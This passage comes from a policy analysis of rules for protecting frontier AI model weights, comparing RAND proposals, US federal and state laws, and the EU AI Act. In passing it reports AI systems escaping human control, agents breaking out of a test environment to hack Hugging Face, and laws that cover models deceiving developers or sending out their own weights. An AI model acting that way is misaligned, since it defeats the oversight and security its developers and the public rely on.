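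The institute first issues a corrective action plan that lists the faults and sets a deadline for each, such as 30 days for a critical failure and 90 for a moderate one. Larkfield reports its progress in monthly calls, and the institute can extend a deadline for good reason. If Larkfield fixes everything in time, it returns to good standing and pays no fine.

Suppose, however, that Larkfield deletes the stray copy but never cuts the number of people with access, because its researchers object. RAND suggests a fine of between $500,000 and $10 million for repeatedly failing to put core controls in place. If the institute decides that Larkfield is wilfully negligent, the fine starts at $10 million and might grow by $5 million a day. RAND would cap the total at a share of annual revenue, perhaps 2 per cent, which for Larkfield is $80 million. The fine would reach the cap after fourteen days of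 daily penalties, and further delay would add nothing. A company that expected to earn more than $80 million by beating a rival to market might well decide to pay the fine.

The power to suspend operations therefore matters more. For severe or repeated violations, the institute could stop Larkfield from training or deploying frontier models until it had fixed the critical faults. Larkfield would then lose the time it was trying to save by neglecting security. The institute could also name the company in an annual public list of violators.

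At every stage, someone other than Larkfield decides whether its security is good enough. The plan still has weaknesses. Penetration tests can reveal vulnerabilities, but when a testing team fails to get in, inspectors would still have to judge whether a better-funded state would have succeeded. The institute would also hold security plans and scan results from every leading developer. Those files would be a valuable target for foreign intelligence services, so the institute would have to guard them at least as well as it expects companies to guard their weights.

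### RAND's ratings of four options

Mitch and colleagues compare SAFE-AI with three other approaches: a security authorisation for developers who sell to federal agencies, certification by an industry consortium, and self-regulation with government help.

| Option | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Success in limiting the burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | High | High | Low |
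| Authorisation for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry-led certification | Medium-low | Medium-low | High |
| Self-regulation with public-private collaboration | Low | Low | High |

The researchers based these judgements on case studies of other American industries, a review of published work, and 17 interviews between January and March 2025. The interviews were mostly about which controls developers found hard and where the government could help. Nobody has observed an AI developer under the first three options, and the scores are not always consistent. For example, the burden of industry certification is rated low in the summary but moderate in a later table.

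The high scores for government standards also assume that Congress passes the law and funds the agency. The ratings are better read as ranking what each design could do if it worked as intended, and RAND does not claim that the top-rated design is the right one. In its view, the choice should depend on how dangerous policymakers believe advanced models to be. They might accept the burden of SAFE-AI if they expect a catastrophe, but probably not if they expect ordinary commercial losses.

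### What Congress has proposed

In a September 2026 letter, a coalition of twenty advocacy organisations urged the Senate's leaders to let the government, not the companies, set binding safety standards for advanced AI. The coalition also wanted compulsory independent audits and freedom for states to set stricter rules than Congress. It was responding to incidents that summer in which AI systems had escaped human control, and its letter did not mention the theft of model weights. The bills before Congress also focus on loss of control, though some do cover weights.

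The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, is the nearest thing to a government standard for weights. The bill would require large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which must explain how they protect nonpublic weights from unauthorised modification or transfer. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for these frameworks, including the part about weights, and would review the requirements at least once a year. Each company would still write its own framework, but it would have to meet the government's minimum. The company could revise its framework if it published a justification for any significant change within 30 days.

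Once a year, an outside auditor with no financial stake in the company would report whether it had substantially complied. Developers would also have to report any unauthorised access, modification or copying of weights within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened. The LessWrong commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that this duty would apply even if no harm had followed. The penalty for a violation would be up to $1 million a day.

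The largest developers, those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending over three years, would also have to hire a licensed verification organisation to assess whether their framework was adequate. That is harder to judge than whether a company had followed its framework. The organisation would send its findings to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time, at least every six months, so the company could not withhold a bad report. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat and one of the bill's two leading sponsors.

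The FRONTIER Act does not specify which attackers a developer must withstand. Under its text, the Under Secretary could set the minimum near SL2 or near SL4. The adequacy test is also vague, because it depends on whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. A very useful model might pass with mediocre security. Compared with SAFE-AI, the bill omits the most important detail, the required level of security, although it does require an official to set one.

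A narrower bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), covers only reporting. A developer would have seven days to tell the Secretary of Commerce about a theft of weights, or about an attempt that had a credible chance of success. It would also have to report near misses that it escaped through luck rather than its safeguards. The government could not use a report to regulate the company or bring a case against it, except to enforce the reporting duty. This should encourage candour, and failure to report could cost up to $2 million a day. But the bill does not require developers to protect weights, so a company could suffer repeated thefts and still comply if it reported each one on time.

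That limitation is part of the bill's appeal to some supporters. In the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network praised it for giving the government a view of powerful models "without dictating how companies innovate". The reports would give officials their first systematic count of attempted thefts, which might strengthen or weaken the case for a protection standard.

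Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would make developers responsible for designing their products to prevent catastrophic risks. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relayed a Reuters report that the bill would also let the government block the release of a model it judged unsafe, subject to a challenge in federal court. The senators had not published any text by mid-September. The developers' responsibility might extend to weak security, but a power to block releases would do little to prevent theft, because a thief can take a model months before its release.

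Reuters and Politico later described a bill that would limit the government more tightly, according to the Iranian agency Mehr News' *تلاش آنتروپیک برای دخالت در قانونگذاری هوش مصنوعی*. The Commerce Department could halt a dangerous model only by persuading a judge to order it. Periodic independent assessments would supply much of the evidence. It is unclear whether this bill is a later version of the senators' draft.

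Other Senate proposals deal with weights more directly. A bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to give the weights to a federal evaluation programme on request, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. That would help the government study a model, but it would also create another copy of the weights to protect. Another bill would have the National Security Agency write a security playbook whose subjects, according to PYMNTS, include protection of weights, insider threats and counterintelligence. Developers could ignore the playbook, but it might give a later regulator a technical standard to adopt.

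*US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that an American AI Security Act followed on 18 September and would impose some kind of mandatory requirement. The report comes from a small news site, and without the official text it is unsafe to assume that the bill sets a standard for model weights.

As of December 2026, all of these are best treated as proposals, and the latest accounts of their progress date from the summer and September. The House referred the AI Incident Reporting Act to its Energy and Commerce Committee on 25 June (LegiScan, *Bill Texts*, 2026) and sent the FRONTIER Act to the same committee and its science committee a month later. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who leads on the FRONTIER Act, hoped for a hearing in November and a possible floor vote in December on a combined bill (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).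 House Speaker Mike Johnson had said that AI legislation could not be rushed. Bills not passed before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

### Objections and replies

Security rules could be ruinously expensive for small companies. A large developer can spread the cost of a security department over billions in revenue, while a start-up has to pay for one before it earns anything. Mitch and colleagues report that many small firms, particularly those with fewer than 50 employees, describe the security rules for federal contractors as a serious barrier to entry. SAFE-AI could draw the same complaint, since even a developer in the bottom tier would have to meet the baseline. If that baseline were near SL3, a laboratory with a modest model would need an insider-threat programme and more than one person's approval for sensitive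 actions. A baseline nearer SL1 would make more sense for models that few people would want to steal.

Obernolte replies that his bill "focuses oversight on the largest developers and most advanced models", in a statement carried by Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. The bill requires a company to have a framework for protecting weights only if it has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. This exempts start-ups, but it also exempts a developer that spent $900 million and trained a model above 10^26 operations. That developer would have to report a theft but not take steps to prevent one, even though its weights might be as dangerous as any other company's. Subsidised penetration tests and staff vetting might serve small developers better than an exemption.

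Some object that security rules would slow American developers in their competition with China. Liccardo, a California Democrat who supports the FRONTIER Act, told Saxena's audience that this is the argument he hears against safety rules. Theft can also shorten the American lead, and a rough calculation with invented numbers shows how to compare the two losses. Suppose American developers are eight months ahead, and a rule would cut the yearly chance of losing that lead to theft from 50 per cent to 20 per cent. The rule would save 2.4 months of lead on average (0.3 × 8), so it would be worth having if it slowed developers by less than 2.4 months. If a thief would gain only half the lead, perhaps because it lacked the chips to make full use of the model, the threshold would fall to 1.2 months. Nobody has published reliable figures for these quantities, so neither side should be confident yet.

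Some Republicans also cite competition with China as a reason for federal law. In FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*, Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who cosponsored the FRONTIER Act, objected to "a patchwork of fifty different state laws". One national standard would be simpler to obey. But the bill would override state rules on the subjects it covers, which is the opposite of what the coalition asked of the Senate. The quality of the federal minimum would then matter more, because no stricter state audit or reporting rule could compensate for a weak one.

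A third complaint concerns compute thresholds, because training compute can be a bad proxy for what a model can do. A specialised biology model might be dangerous at 10^24 operations, while a larger general model might be harmless. The proxy also gets worse as training methods improve. If developers learned to train ten times more efficiently, an ability that needs 2 × 10^26 operations today would need 2 × 10^25, and under SAFE-AI the new model would drop into the middle tier, with no duty to keep out state attackers. The FRONTIER Act is particularly weak here because it lets the Under Secretary raise its thresholds but not lower them. The Under Secretary could therefore exempt models that turn out safer than expected, but could not cover small models that turn out more dangerous.

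Supporters defend compute thresholds because a developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training begins, and an inspector can check the figure against hardware records. Capability tests come later, when there is already a model to steal, and their results depend on how much effort the testers made. The AI Incident Reporting Act nevertheless allows the Secretary to use capability thresholds. The sensible compromise is to use compute to determine who must register and protect a model during training, then use test results to raise or lower the security requirements for the finished model.

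The most awkward objection is that if openly released models trail the best closed ones by only a few months, a thief who steals a closed model gains only those months. Suppose the gap is six months and the thief gets the weights two months after training ends. Four months later, anyone can download a model that is as good. On this view, a developer gains very little by spending years rebuilding its systems to resist a foreign intelligence service.

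The objection holds for any model whose important abilities an open model already matches, and a sensible rule would relax its requirements at that point. But a state that could steal each new model, not just one, would stay near the frontier permanently, and the developer's secure facilities would protect every later model as well as the first. Theft also takes away months that defenders could use. When a model can find software flaws, its developer can let trusted companies use it to repair their systems before attackers have a comparable model. General benchmark scores may also understate the gap between open and closed models in dangerous abilities, particularly if the developers of open models remove some of those abilities before release.

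If these replies fail, the objection applies to company policies too, because it is an objection to any spending on weight security, whether or not the government requires it. It is also hard to reconcile with the argument about China. If a lead of a few months is so valuable that the country should not slow its developers down, it is also worth protecting from theft.

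## The case for laws that hold companies to their own written policies

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that lets developers write their own policies rather than setting a government security standard. Developers must publish their policies, follow them and report certain incidents to the state. If they don't, the state's attorney general can sue for a penalty. Supporters call this approach "trust but verify", a phrase from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). A working group prepared the report for Governor Gavin Newsom, who signed California's law, SB 53, three months later.

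Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that lawmakers face an "evidence dilemma". If they write detailed rules now, they may entrench measures that don't work, but if they wait, the public may suffer harm that a rule would have prevented. Under SB 53, developers choose the safeguards because they hold much of the technical knowledge, and they disclose the evidence behind them. Public bodies then check the companies' claims, and lawmakers can write later rules with a better idea of what works. Singer and colleagues therefore see SB 53 as a first step that "will not, and should not, be the final chapter".

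The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) treats compulsory transparency as the right starting point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes SB 53 as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into something officials can monitor and enforce.

The reasoning fits some security measures better than others. RAND's experts agreed on so little at SL4 and SL5 that a legislature requiring particular measures at those levels today might well choose badly, and it would learn from what each developer tries. But the evidence dilemma is a poor reason to let companies decide whether to adopt uncontroversial measures, such as multifactor authentication and encrypted storage.

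Singer and colleagues identify several choices that will shape how well SB 53 works, including which companies it covers, how detailed their policies must be, and how officials sort the incident reports they receive. Officials control only some of these choices. The statute sets the thresholds for coverage, and the state's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to them, first by January 2027 and then annually. SB 53 doesn't specify how much a company must reveal about each subject, so the level of detail will depend largely on what the attorney general accepts as compliant.

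Several contributors to the Carnegie report have since moved to organisations with a stake in these choices. One author works at Anthropic, an adviser has joined OpenAI, and another author works at the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' reports.

### What the three state laws require

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out that the three states used the same template. Each law applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The main duties fall on "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. These developers must publish a "frontier AI framework" covering ten subjects, from capability thresholds to internal governance. The seventh is "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights from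 unauthorized modification or transfer", whether by insiders or outsiders.

The comparison below follows AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
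| What a large developer must write about weights | How it "approaches" securing them | "In detail", how it "handles" securing them | How it "approaches" securing them |
| Minimum level of protection | None | None | None |
| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
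| Duty to have a framework begins | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |

None of the laws specifies which attackers a developer must withstand or which controls it must install. They also don't define "unreleased". The word probably covers any weights the developer hasn't published, including those of a model that customers use over the internet. But a company could argue that it covers only models not yet on sale, which would leave out the copies that are hardest to protect.

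A small developer that trains a frontier model has fewer duties, but it must still report critical safety incidents. The penalty clauses in all three laws name only large frontier developers, so a smaller company that failed to report would face no fine under those clauses. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that New York's law covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and exempts academic institutions. SB 53 has neither limit and may apply to developers outside California.

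New York's act requires detail, which makes an evasive answer harder to defend. The act also created an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write rules to carry it out. The office can consider further reporting and publication requirements, such as having companies send it their frameworks. This power seems unlikely to extend to setting a minimum level of protection, because the act lets companies choose their own practices.

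Illinois's duty to describe and follow a policy on model weights appears to begin on 1 January 2028. In the text that the legislature passed, the duty is in the section on frameworks, which opens with the words "Beginning January 1, 2028". A summary in the National Law Review also gives 2028 for the framework. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks new technology laws, lists the act's cybersecurity rules as in force from 1 January 2027, probably because the act as a whole takes effect then. Incident reporting has no separate starting date, so it begins with the act in 2027, as does the requirement to file a disclosure statement giving a company's ownership and contacts.

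A developer large enough for Illinois's law already has to publish and follow a framework in California, so the delay mainly affects the audit, which no other state requires. From 2028, a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year to report whether it has substantially complied with the framework section. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the company, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor sees the full documents, and the public gets a version with sensitive passages removed.

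Companies will probably remove much of the material on weights before publishing their policies. All three laws let a company leave out whatever it must to protect its cybersecurity, its trade secrets or national security. The company must describe the kind of material it removed and keep the full text for five years, but it doesn't automatically send that text to the state. So in California, a company could comply with a published policy that contains little public detail about how it protects weights.

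The laws also let a company weaken its framework, as long as it publishes any material change with a justification within 30 days. A developer could therefore drop an inconvenient control just before a launch and, on one reading, wait up to a month to explain why. Anthropic's decision in May 2025 to exclude more insiders from its security standard would have been lawful under this rule, provided the company gave a reason.

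### How the European version differs

The European Union's AI Act imposes a security duty directly instead of holding companies to their own promises. Article 55 requires the provider of a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. That is a tenth of the American threshold, and the act has no revenue test. The European Commission can decide that a company's protection is inadequate, so a company can't comply just by following its own weak policy.

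The act doesn't define "adequate". To make the duty more concrete, the Commission published a Code of Practice in July 2025, which independent experts drafted with advice from companies and others. Signing is voluntary. A company that signs can use the code to show that it meets Article 55, while one that declines has to show in some other way that its protection is adequate. The duty itself is compulsory, so a company that withdrew from the code would still have to meet it.

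A signatory must first set a Security Goal, which names the attackers its measures should stop. The goal must cover non-state outsiders, insiders, and any other attackers the company should expect given its models' current and likely future capabilities. In RAND's terms, this starts at about OC3, the class of criminal gangs and insiders, and might extend to state attackers for a model that a foreign government badly wanted. A goal that excluded sophisticated insiders, as Anthropic's standard did in May 2025, would give European officials good reason to question it.

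The code then lists controls for reaching the goal. A signatory keeps a register of every device and location that stores its weights, encrypts them in storage and in transit, and allows access only to people and software that need it. It checks the backgrounds of people who could reach the weights and has teams test its defences by attacking them. A company may replace a listed control with another measure that achieves the same objective. The security commitment doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. This exemption addresses the complaint that a rule would force companies to guard what is already available for free.

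The list of signatories the Commission published in August 2025 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, the one that covers weights. Meta refused to sign, but Article 55 still applies to its models if they pose systemic risk.

The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then it has been able to demand documents and information from a provider, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and tell the provider to take corrective measures. It can also have a model withdrawn from the European market. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider that put a model on the market before August 2025 has until August 2027 to make that model comply.

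Requests for information are probably the Commission's easiest way to examine how a company guards its weights. A request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information and set a deadline. A company that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers risks a fine. Larkfield, the imaginary developer, failed an audit under RAND's SAFE-AI plan because it had forgotten a third copy of its weights. The Commission could ask Larkfield for its Security Goal, its register of locations and the results of its last penetration test. A register that left out the third copy would be an incorrect answer, but the Commission would still need an inspection, an expert or an informant to discover the omission.

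The European approach therefore lets officials judge the policy itself, which officials in the three American states cannot do. It also gives companies less certainty, since nobody can be sure what "adequate" requires until the Commission or a court applies it to a real case. A company could spend heavily on SL3 measures and learn afterwards that officials expected more. Signing the code reduces that risk, so even a company that dislikes the act has a reason to sign.

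### Weights are copied and nobody has been hurt

Suppose Larkfield serves customers in all three states and in Europe and has signed the European code. At nine o'clock on Monday, 1 March 2027, its engineers discover that a human intruder has copied the weights of its newest model to a server abroad. There's no sign that anyone has used the copy.

Larkfield doesn't have to report the theft under California's SB 53. The law requires companies to report a "critical safety incident", but unauthorised access to model weights, or their modification or exfiltration, counts as one only if it "results in death or bodily injury". New York and Illinois use the same definition, so neither California's 15-day reporting period nor the 72-hour periods in the other two states have started.

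Other parts of the definition don't cover the theft of weights. One covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has occurred, but the copying itself has harmed nobody in the relevant sense. The law defines such a risk by what a frontier model does, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without human supervision, so a human stealing a file worth more than a billion dollars doesn't qualify. All three laws also exclude a fall in a company's share value from the property losses they count.

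The states have a 24-hour rule for emergencies, but it has the same gap. It applies when a developer discovers that a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and a theft becomes a critical safety incident only after it has injured someone. If Larkfield learned that the thieves planned to use the model to attack a hospital the next day, the rule, read literally, would not require it to warn anyone.

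A model that secretly sent its own weights to an outside server could trigger a report, even though a foreign intelligence service's theft of the same file would not. All three laws count incidents in which a frontier model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, even if no one is injured, provided that the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

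Larkfield must tell the European Union, however. Under the code, a signatory sends an initial report to the Commission's AI Office within five days of learning that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, which expressly includes the exfiltration of weights. Larkfield's report is due by Saturday, 6 March. It is less clear whether a company that hasn't signed the code would have to report. Article 55 requires every provider to report serious incidents without undue delay, but the act defines these mainly by their consequences, such as death, serious harm to property or disruption of critical infrastructure.

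Suppose next that criminals use the stolen model to attack a hospital's computers, and the attack injures a patient. On Monday, 24 May, investigators give Larkfield good evidence of the connection. Larkfield must report to New York and Illinois by Thursday, 27 May, and to California by 8 June, unless an imminent danger shortens the deadline to 24 hours.

| Law | While nobody has been hurt | After Larkfield learns of an injury |
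|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | No report | California Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days |
| RAISE Act | No report | Office in the Department of Financial Services, within 72 hours |
| SB 315 | No report | Illinois's emergency management agency and attorney general, within 72 hours |
| EU Code of Practice (signatories) | AI Office, within five days | AI Office, within 10 days for a death or 15 for serious harm to health |

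The three states would hear about the theft at least 12 weeks after it was discovered, too late to prevent the harm. They might never hear about it, because Larkfield can't see what a thief does with the copy and may not find out that its model contributed to an injury. Thefts that are harder to trace are therefore less likely to be reported.

Lawmakers have written wider rules. An earlier version of New York's act listed theft of weights, unauthorised access to them and their escape as safety incidents, according to a separate analysis in the National Law Review. The governor negotiated changes with the legislature and signed the amended text in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended act adopted California's injury condition. The two bills in Congress that would require reports of stolen weights have no such condition.

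SB 53's chapter on whistleblowers has a broader definition that also covers theft resulting in damage to or loss of property. That definition determines which employees the chapter protects, but it doesn't extend the company's duty to report. If a security engineer at Larkfield whose job included managing the risk of theft had reasonable cause to believe that the company had broken its own framework, she could tell the attorney general, and Larkfield could not lawfully retaliate. Illinois also protects such employees, but New York's amended act has no equivalent section.

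Larkfield's own promises might also bind it. If its framework promised to notify the authorities of any theft within 48 hours, failing to do so would breach its duty to follow its own policy. If it told the public in March that it had followed its framework on weights, knowing this was false, it could face a penalty in California, but it might make no statement at all.

### Can a company promise little and comply fully?

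Critics of these laws object that a company can fully comply by writing an undemanding policy and following it. A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier draft of SB 53 described it as a bill that "does not prescribe any particular standards for these plans", and the final act didn't add any.

Larkfield could, for instance, declare that it protects its weights against amateur hackers (roughly SL1). If it did so, the attorneys general of California, New York and Illinois would have no broken promise to act on, and Illinois's auditor would have to report that the company had complied. The framework would have to describe how Larkfield approached national and international standards, but the company could say it had considered them and adopted few. Only the European Commission could tell Larkfield that its protection was too weak.

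The laws may even reward vagueness. A developer can face a penalty for breaking its own framework, so its lawyers have a reason to prefer a promise like "We protect our weights with strong, industry-leading controls" to one like "No employee can copy a full set of weights without the approval of two colleagues." An investigator could quickly establish a breach of the second promise, while lawyers could argue about the first for years. It will be hard to tell how often the laws have this effect, because some companies were already narrowing their promises before SB 53 took effect.

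Defenders reply that disclosure has value even when the promise is weak. Once policies are public, customers, reporters and legislators can see when one developer plans to defend against criminal gangs and another only against amateurs. The companies had largely begun to publish such policies on their own, but SB 53 stops them from quitting when publication becomes embarrassing. Legislators can also use the policies to set a minimum standard. If four large developers describe a control that a fifth rejects, the fifth can't easily argue that the control is impossible.

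Holding companies to their written policies works only if the documents contain enough detail to compare, and the right to remove sensitive passages reduces that detail. A company has good reason to hide the design of its defences but much less reason to hide the class of attacker it plans to stop, which officials could require it to disclose without helping thieves. New York's new office has the best legal basis for requiring this, because the state requires companies to describe their practices "in detail".

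Defenders also point out that a published promise gives prosecutors something to enforce. Under SB 53, a company faces a penalty for failing to follow its framework. It faces another for making a materially misleading public statement about whether it did, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. These penalties are a real change for a company that breaks specific promises.

The amounts are small, though. Larkfield's revenue of $4 billion a year is about $457,000 an hour, so a $1 million penalty equals a little over two hours of revenue, and a $3 million penalty equals less than seven hours. The European maximum would be $120 million, or nearly 11 days of revenue. An attorney general might allege many violations at once, and a company might fear the scandal more than the fine. But if a control would delay a launch by a month, the American penalties alone wouldn't persuade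 a company that considered only money to keep the control.

A penalty also requires someone to find out about the violation. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the act "provides no systematic way to verify compliance" and leaves enforcement dependent on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. This gap is particularly serious for weight security, because no customer will notice an extra copy of the weights on a research server.

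Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote SB 53, had included third-party audits in an earlier bill, which Newsom vetoed, but left them out of SB 53. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reported in February that he expected them to return under the next governor and thought it too early to judge whether SB 53 worked. Illinois's audit would help from 2028, because an auditor with access to the company could discover the spare copy, but it can't make the company's underlying promise any stronger.

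### What the case against OpenAI adds

California's lawsuit against OpenAI is an early example of how prosecutors might use a company's statements. Attorney General Rob Bonta filed it on 16 November 2026 because OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test environment in July and hacked into Hugging Face. He accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He also calls OpenAI's promises about safety and security deceptive, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

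The allegations are untested, and they concern control of a model rather than theft. They still support the argument that statements create evidence, because Bonta has sued over the difference between the company's assurances and its conduct. However, the claims the two outlets describe rest on laws that predate SB 53 and already let prosecutors punish misleading statements. SB 53 adds a duty to make statements about specific subjects, including weights, so a developer can't lower its legal risk by staying silent.

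The older laws also offer stronger remedies in some respects. SB 53 provides for civil penalties, while Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the conduct he describes. The public nuisance claim may matter most for companies that promise little. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes the state's view that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" given how OpenAI tested its models. The state is accusing the company of endangering people, which doesn't depend on a broken promise. If a court accepted the theory and extended it to stolen weights, a developer with an honest but weak policy could still be liable. Such a case would probably come after the harm, and setting a security standard through rulings on individual companies would be slow.

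California has begun to go beyond holding companies to their own written policies. In September 2026 Newsom signed one law that sets standards for independent verification organisations and another that creates a registry of AI auditors. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a state legislator who worked on them, warned in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) that evaluators sign contracts with the companies they examine, which can create a conflict of interest.

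On 18 November, Newsom released recommendations that go much further. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that they call for the state, "not companies themselves", to set baseline standards for all AI companies, with independent testing and verification at every stage of a model's development. They would also expand incident reporting. The published outline doesn't mention theft of weights, but the baseline could include minimum protections for them, and the expanded reporting rules could cover thefts that haven't killed or injured anyone.

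The recommendations are not yet law. They go to a legislature due to return on 7 December, and Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor in January, has pledged to follow through on them, according to Wiblin in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*. If the legislature adopts the proposal, California's developers will still write their own policies, but the state will set a minimum standard for those policies.

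## Making a voluntary standard binding through contracts, certification and export licences

Bodies other than legislatures can also turn a security guideline into an obligation. A government agency can write a required security level into a purchase contract, an industry body can require it for a certificate, and the Commerce Department can make it a condition of an export licence. Courts and regulators can also act against a company that misdescribes its security or takes too little care. Supporters of this approach point out that it needs no new regulator and that officials could start with powers they already hold. In most of these arrangements, the developer accepts the duty in return for a contract, certificate or licence, so it can usually avoid the duty by forgoing that benefit.

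Some of these routes have much more law behind them than others. American courts have long handled cases about false claims for payment, deceptive advertising and negligence, and have applied all three to cybersecurity, although there is no well-known ruling about stolen model weights. RAND's designs for federal purchasing and industry certification, called SecureAI and FASSO, are hypothetical. The Commerce Department wrote an export rule for weights in January 2025 but abandoned it two days before companies had to start complying.

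### Selling to the federal government

Under SecureAI, a developer could not sell an AI system to a federal agency until it showed that its security met a set standard. Mitch and colleagues designed the scheme to work without an act of Congress. The White House's Office of Management and Budget would issue the policy, and the council that writes federal purchasing rules would add a matching clause to contracts. The General Services Administration would run the checks by extending FedRAMP, its programme for approving cloud services.

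The scheme would fill a gap. Agencies can already use models from OpenAI and Anthropic through approved cloud services. Mitch and colleagues note that this lets developers sell to the government without applying all the security controls to the systems where they build the models. The copy that officials use may therefore be well protected while the developer keeps the same weights on a less secure network.

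SecureAI would set the required level of security by the kind of government data the model handles.

| Tier | Example of data | Effect if someone tampers with the model | Equivalent RAND level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Personal or financial records, such as staff files | Moderate | SL1 to SL3 |
| Moderate | Law enforcement or critical infrastructure data | Serious | SL4 |
| High | Secret and top-secret material | Severe or catastrophic | SL5 |

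The top tier is stricter than anything in SAFE-AI, RAND's plan for a regulator. But RAND designed the tiers to keep agencies from relying on a corrupted model, and they are less suited to preventing theft. A developer whose model could help design a biological weapon might sell the government only a tool for sorting job applications, which would put it in the lowest tier, perhaps at SL1. An agency worried about theft would have to consider what the model can do as well as what data it handles. It would also have to make the authorisation cover every copy of the weights, because a thief could steal the copy that serves the public if it is easier to reach than the government's.

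To get an authorisation, the developer would hire an assessor accredited by the programme and submit a security plan. The authorisation might last two years. During that time the developer would scan its systems, report incidents and be reassessed after any major change to the model. If it didn't fix a serious fault, the programme office could bar it from new federal work, revoke the authorisation and alert the other agencies that use its models.

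The penalty is only as large as the federal business the company would lose. Suppose that Larkfield, the imaginary developer with revenue of $4 billion, earns $120 million a year from contracts that require SL4, and that moving from SL3 to SL4 would cost it $300 million a year. It would save money by giving up the contracts. Mitch and colleagues expect this possibility to restrain the government too, since an agency that demanded too much could lose access to the best models. A federal contract also brings prestige and reassures other customers, which might keep some developers in the scheme even at a loss. But a later administration could withdraw the policy as easily as this one could issue it.

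Federal contractors already face a second source of pressure under the False Claims Act, which makes a company liable if it knowingly submits a false claim for government money. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. The company owes three times what the government lost, plus a penalty for each claim. The Justice Department can sue, and so can a private person, who may keep between 15 and 30 per cent of the money recovered. Since 2021 the department has deliberately used the act against contractors that misstate their cybersecurity, and several defence contractors have paid settlements. The department can sue even if no breach has occurred, because the violation is the false request for payment.

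In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court held that a misstatement violates the False Claims Act only if it is material to the government's decision to pay. If an agency knows that a supplier has broken a requirement and keeps paying anyway, that is strong evidence that the requirement wasn't material. An agency that wanted to protect weights could therefore name the security level in the contract, make payment depend on it, and stop paying when the developer falls short. It could already do this in a single contract, without SecureAI. A developer that admits its shortcomings before it bills the government faces little risk under the act, though it may still lose the contract.

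### Certification by an industry body

FASSO, short for Frontier AI Security Standards Organization, would be a consortium with committees of developers and security experts. One committee would write the standard, and others would accredit auditors, review their findings and settle disputes. Government officials could take part without a vote. Mitch and colleagues found no existing body on this scale but thought the Frontier Model Forum or the Coalition for Secure AI, two industry groups that already share security practices, could grow into one.

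The duty would come from the membership agreement. A developer that broke it could publicly lose its certificate.

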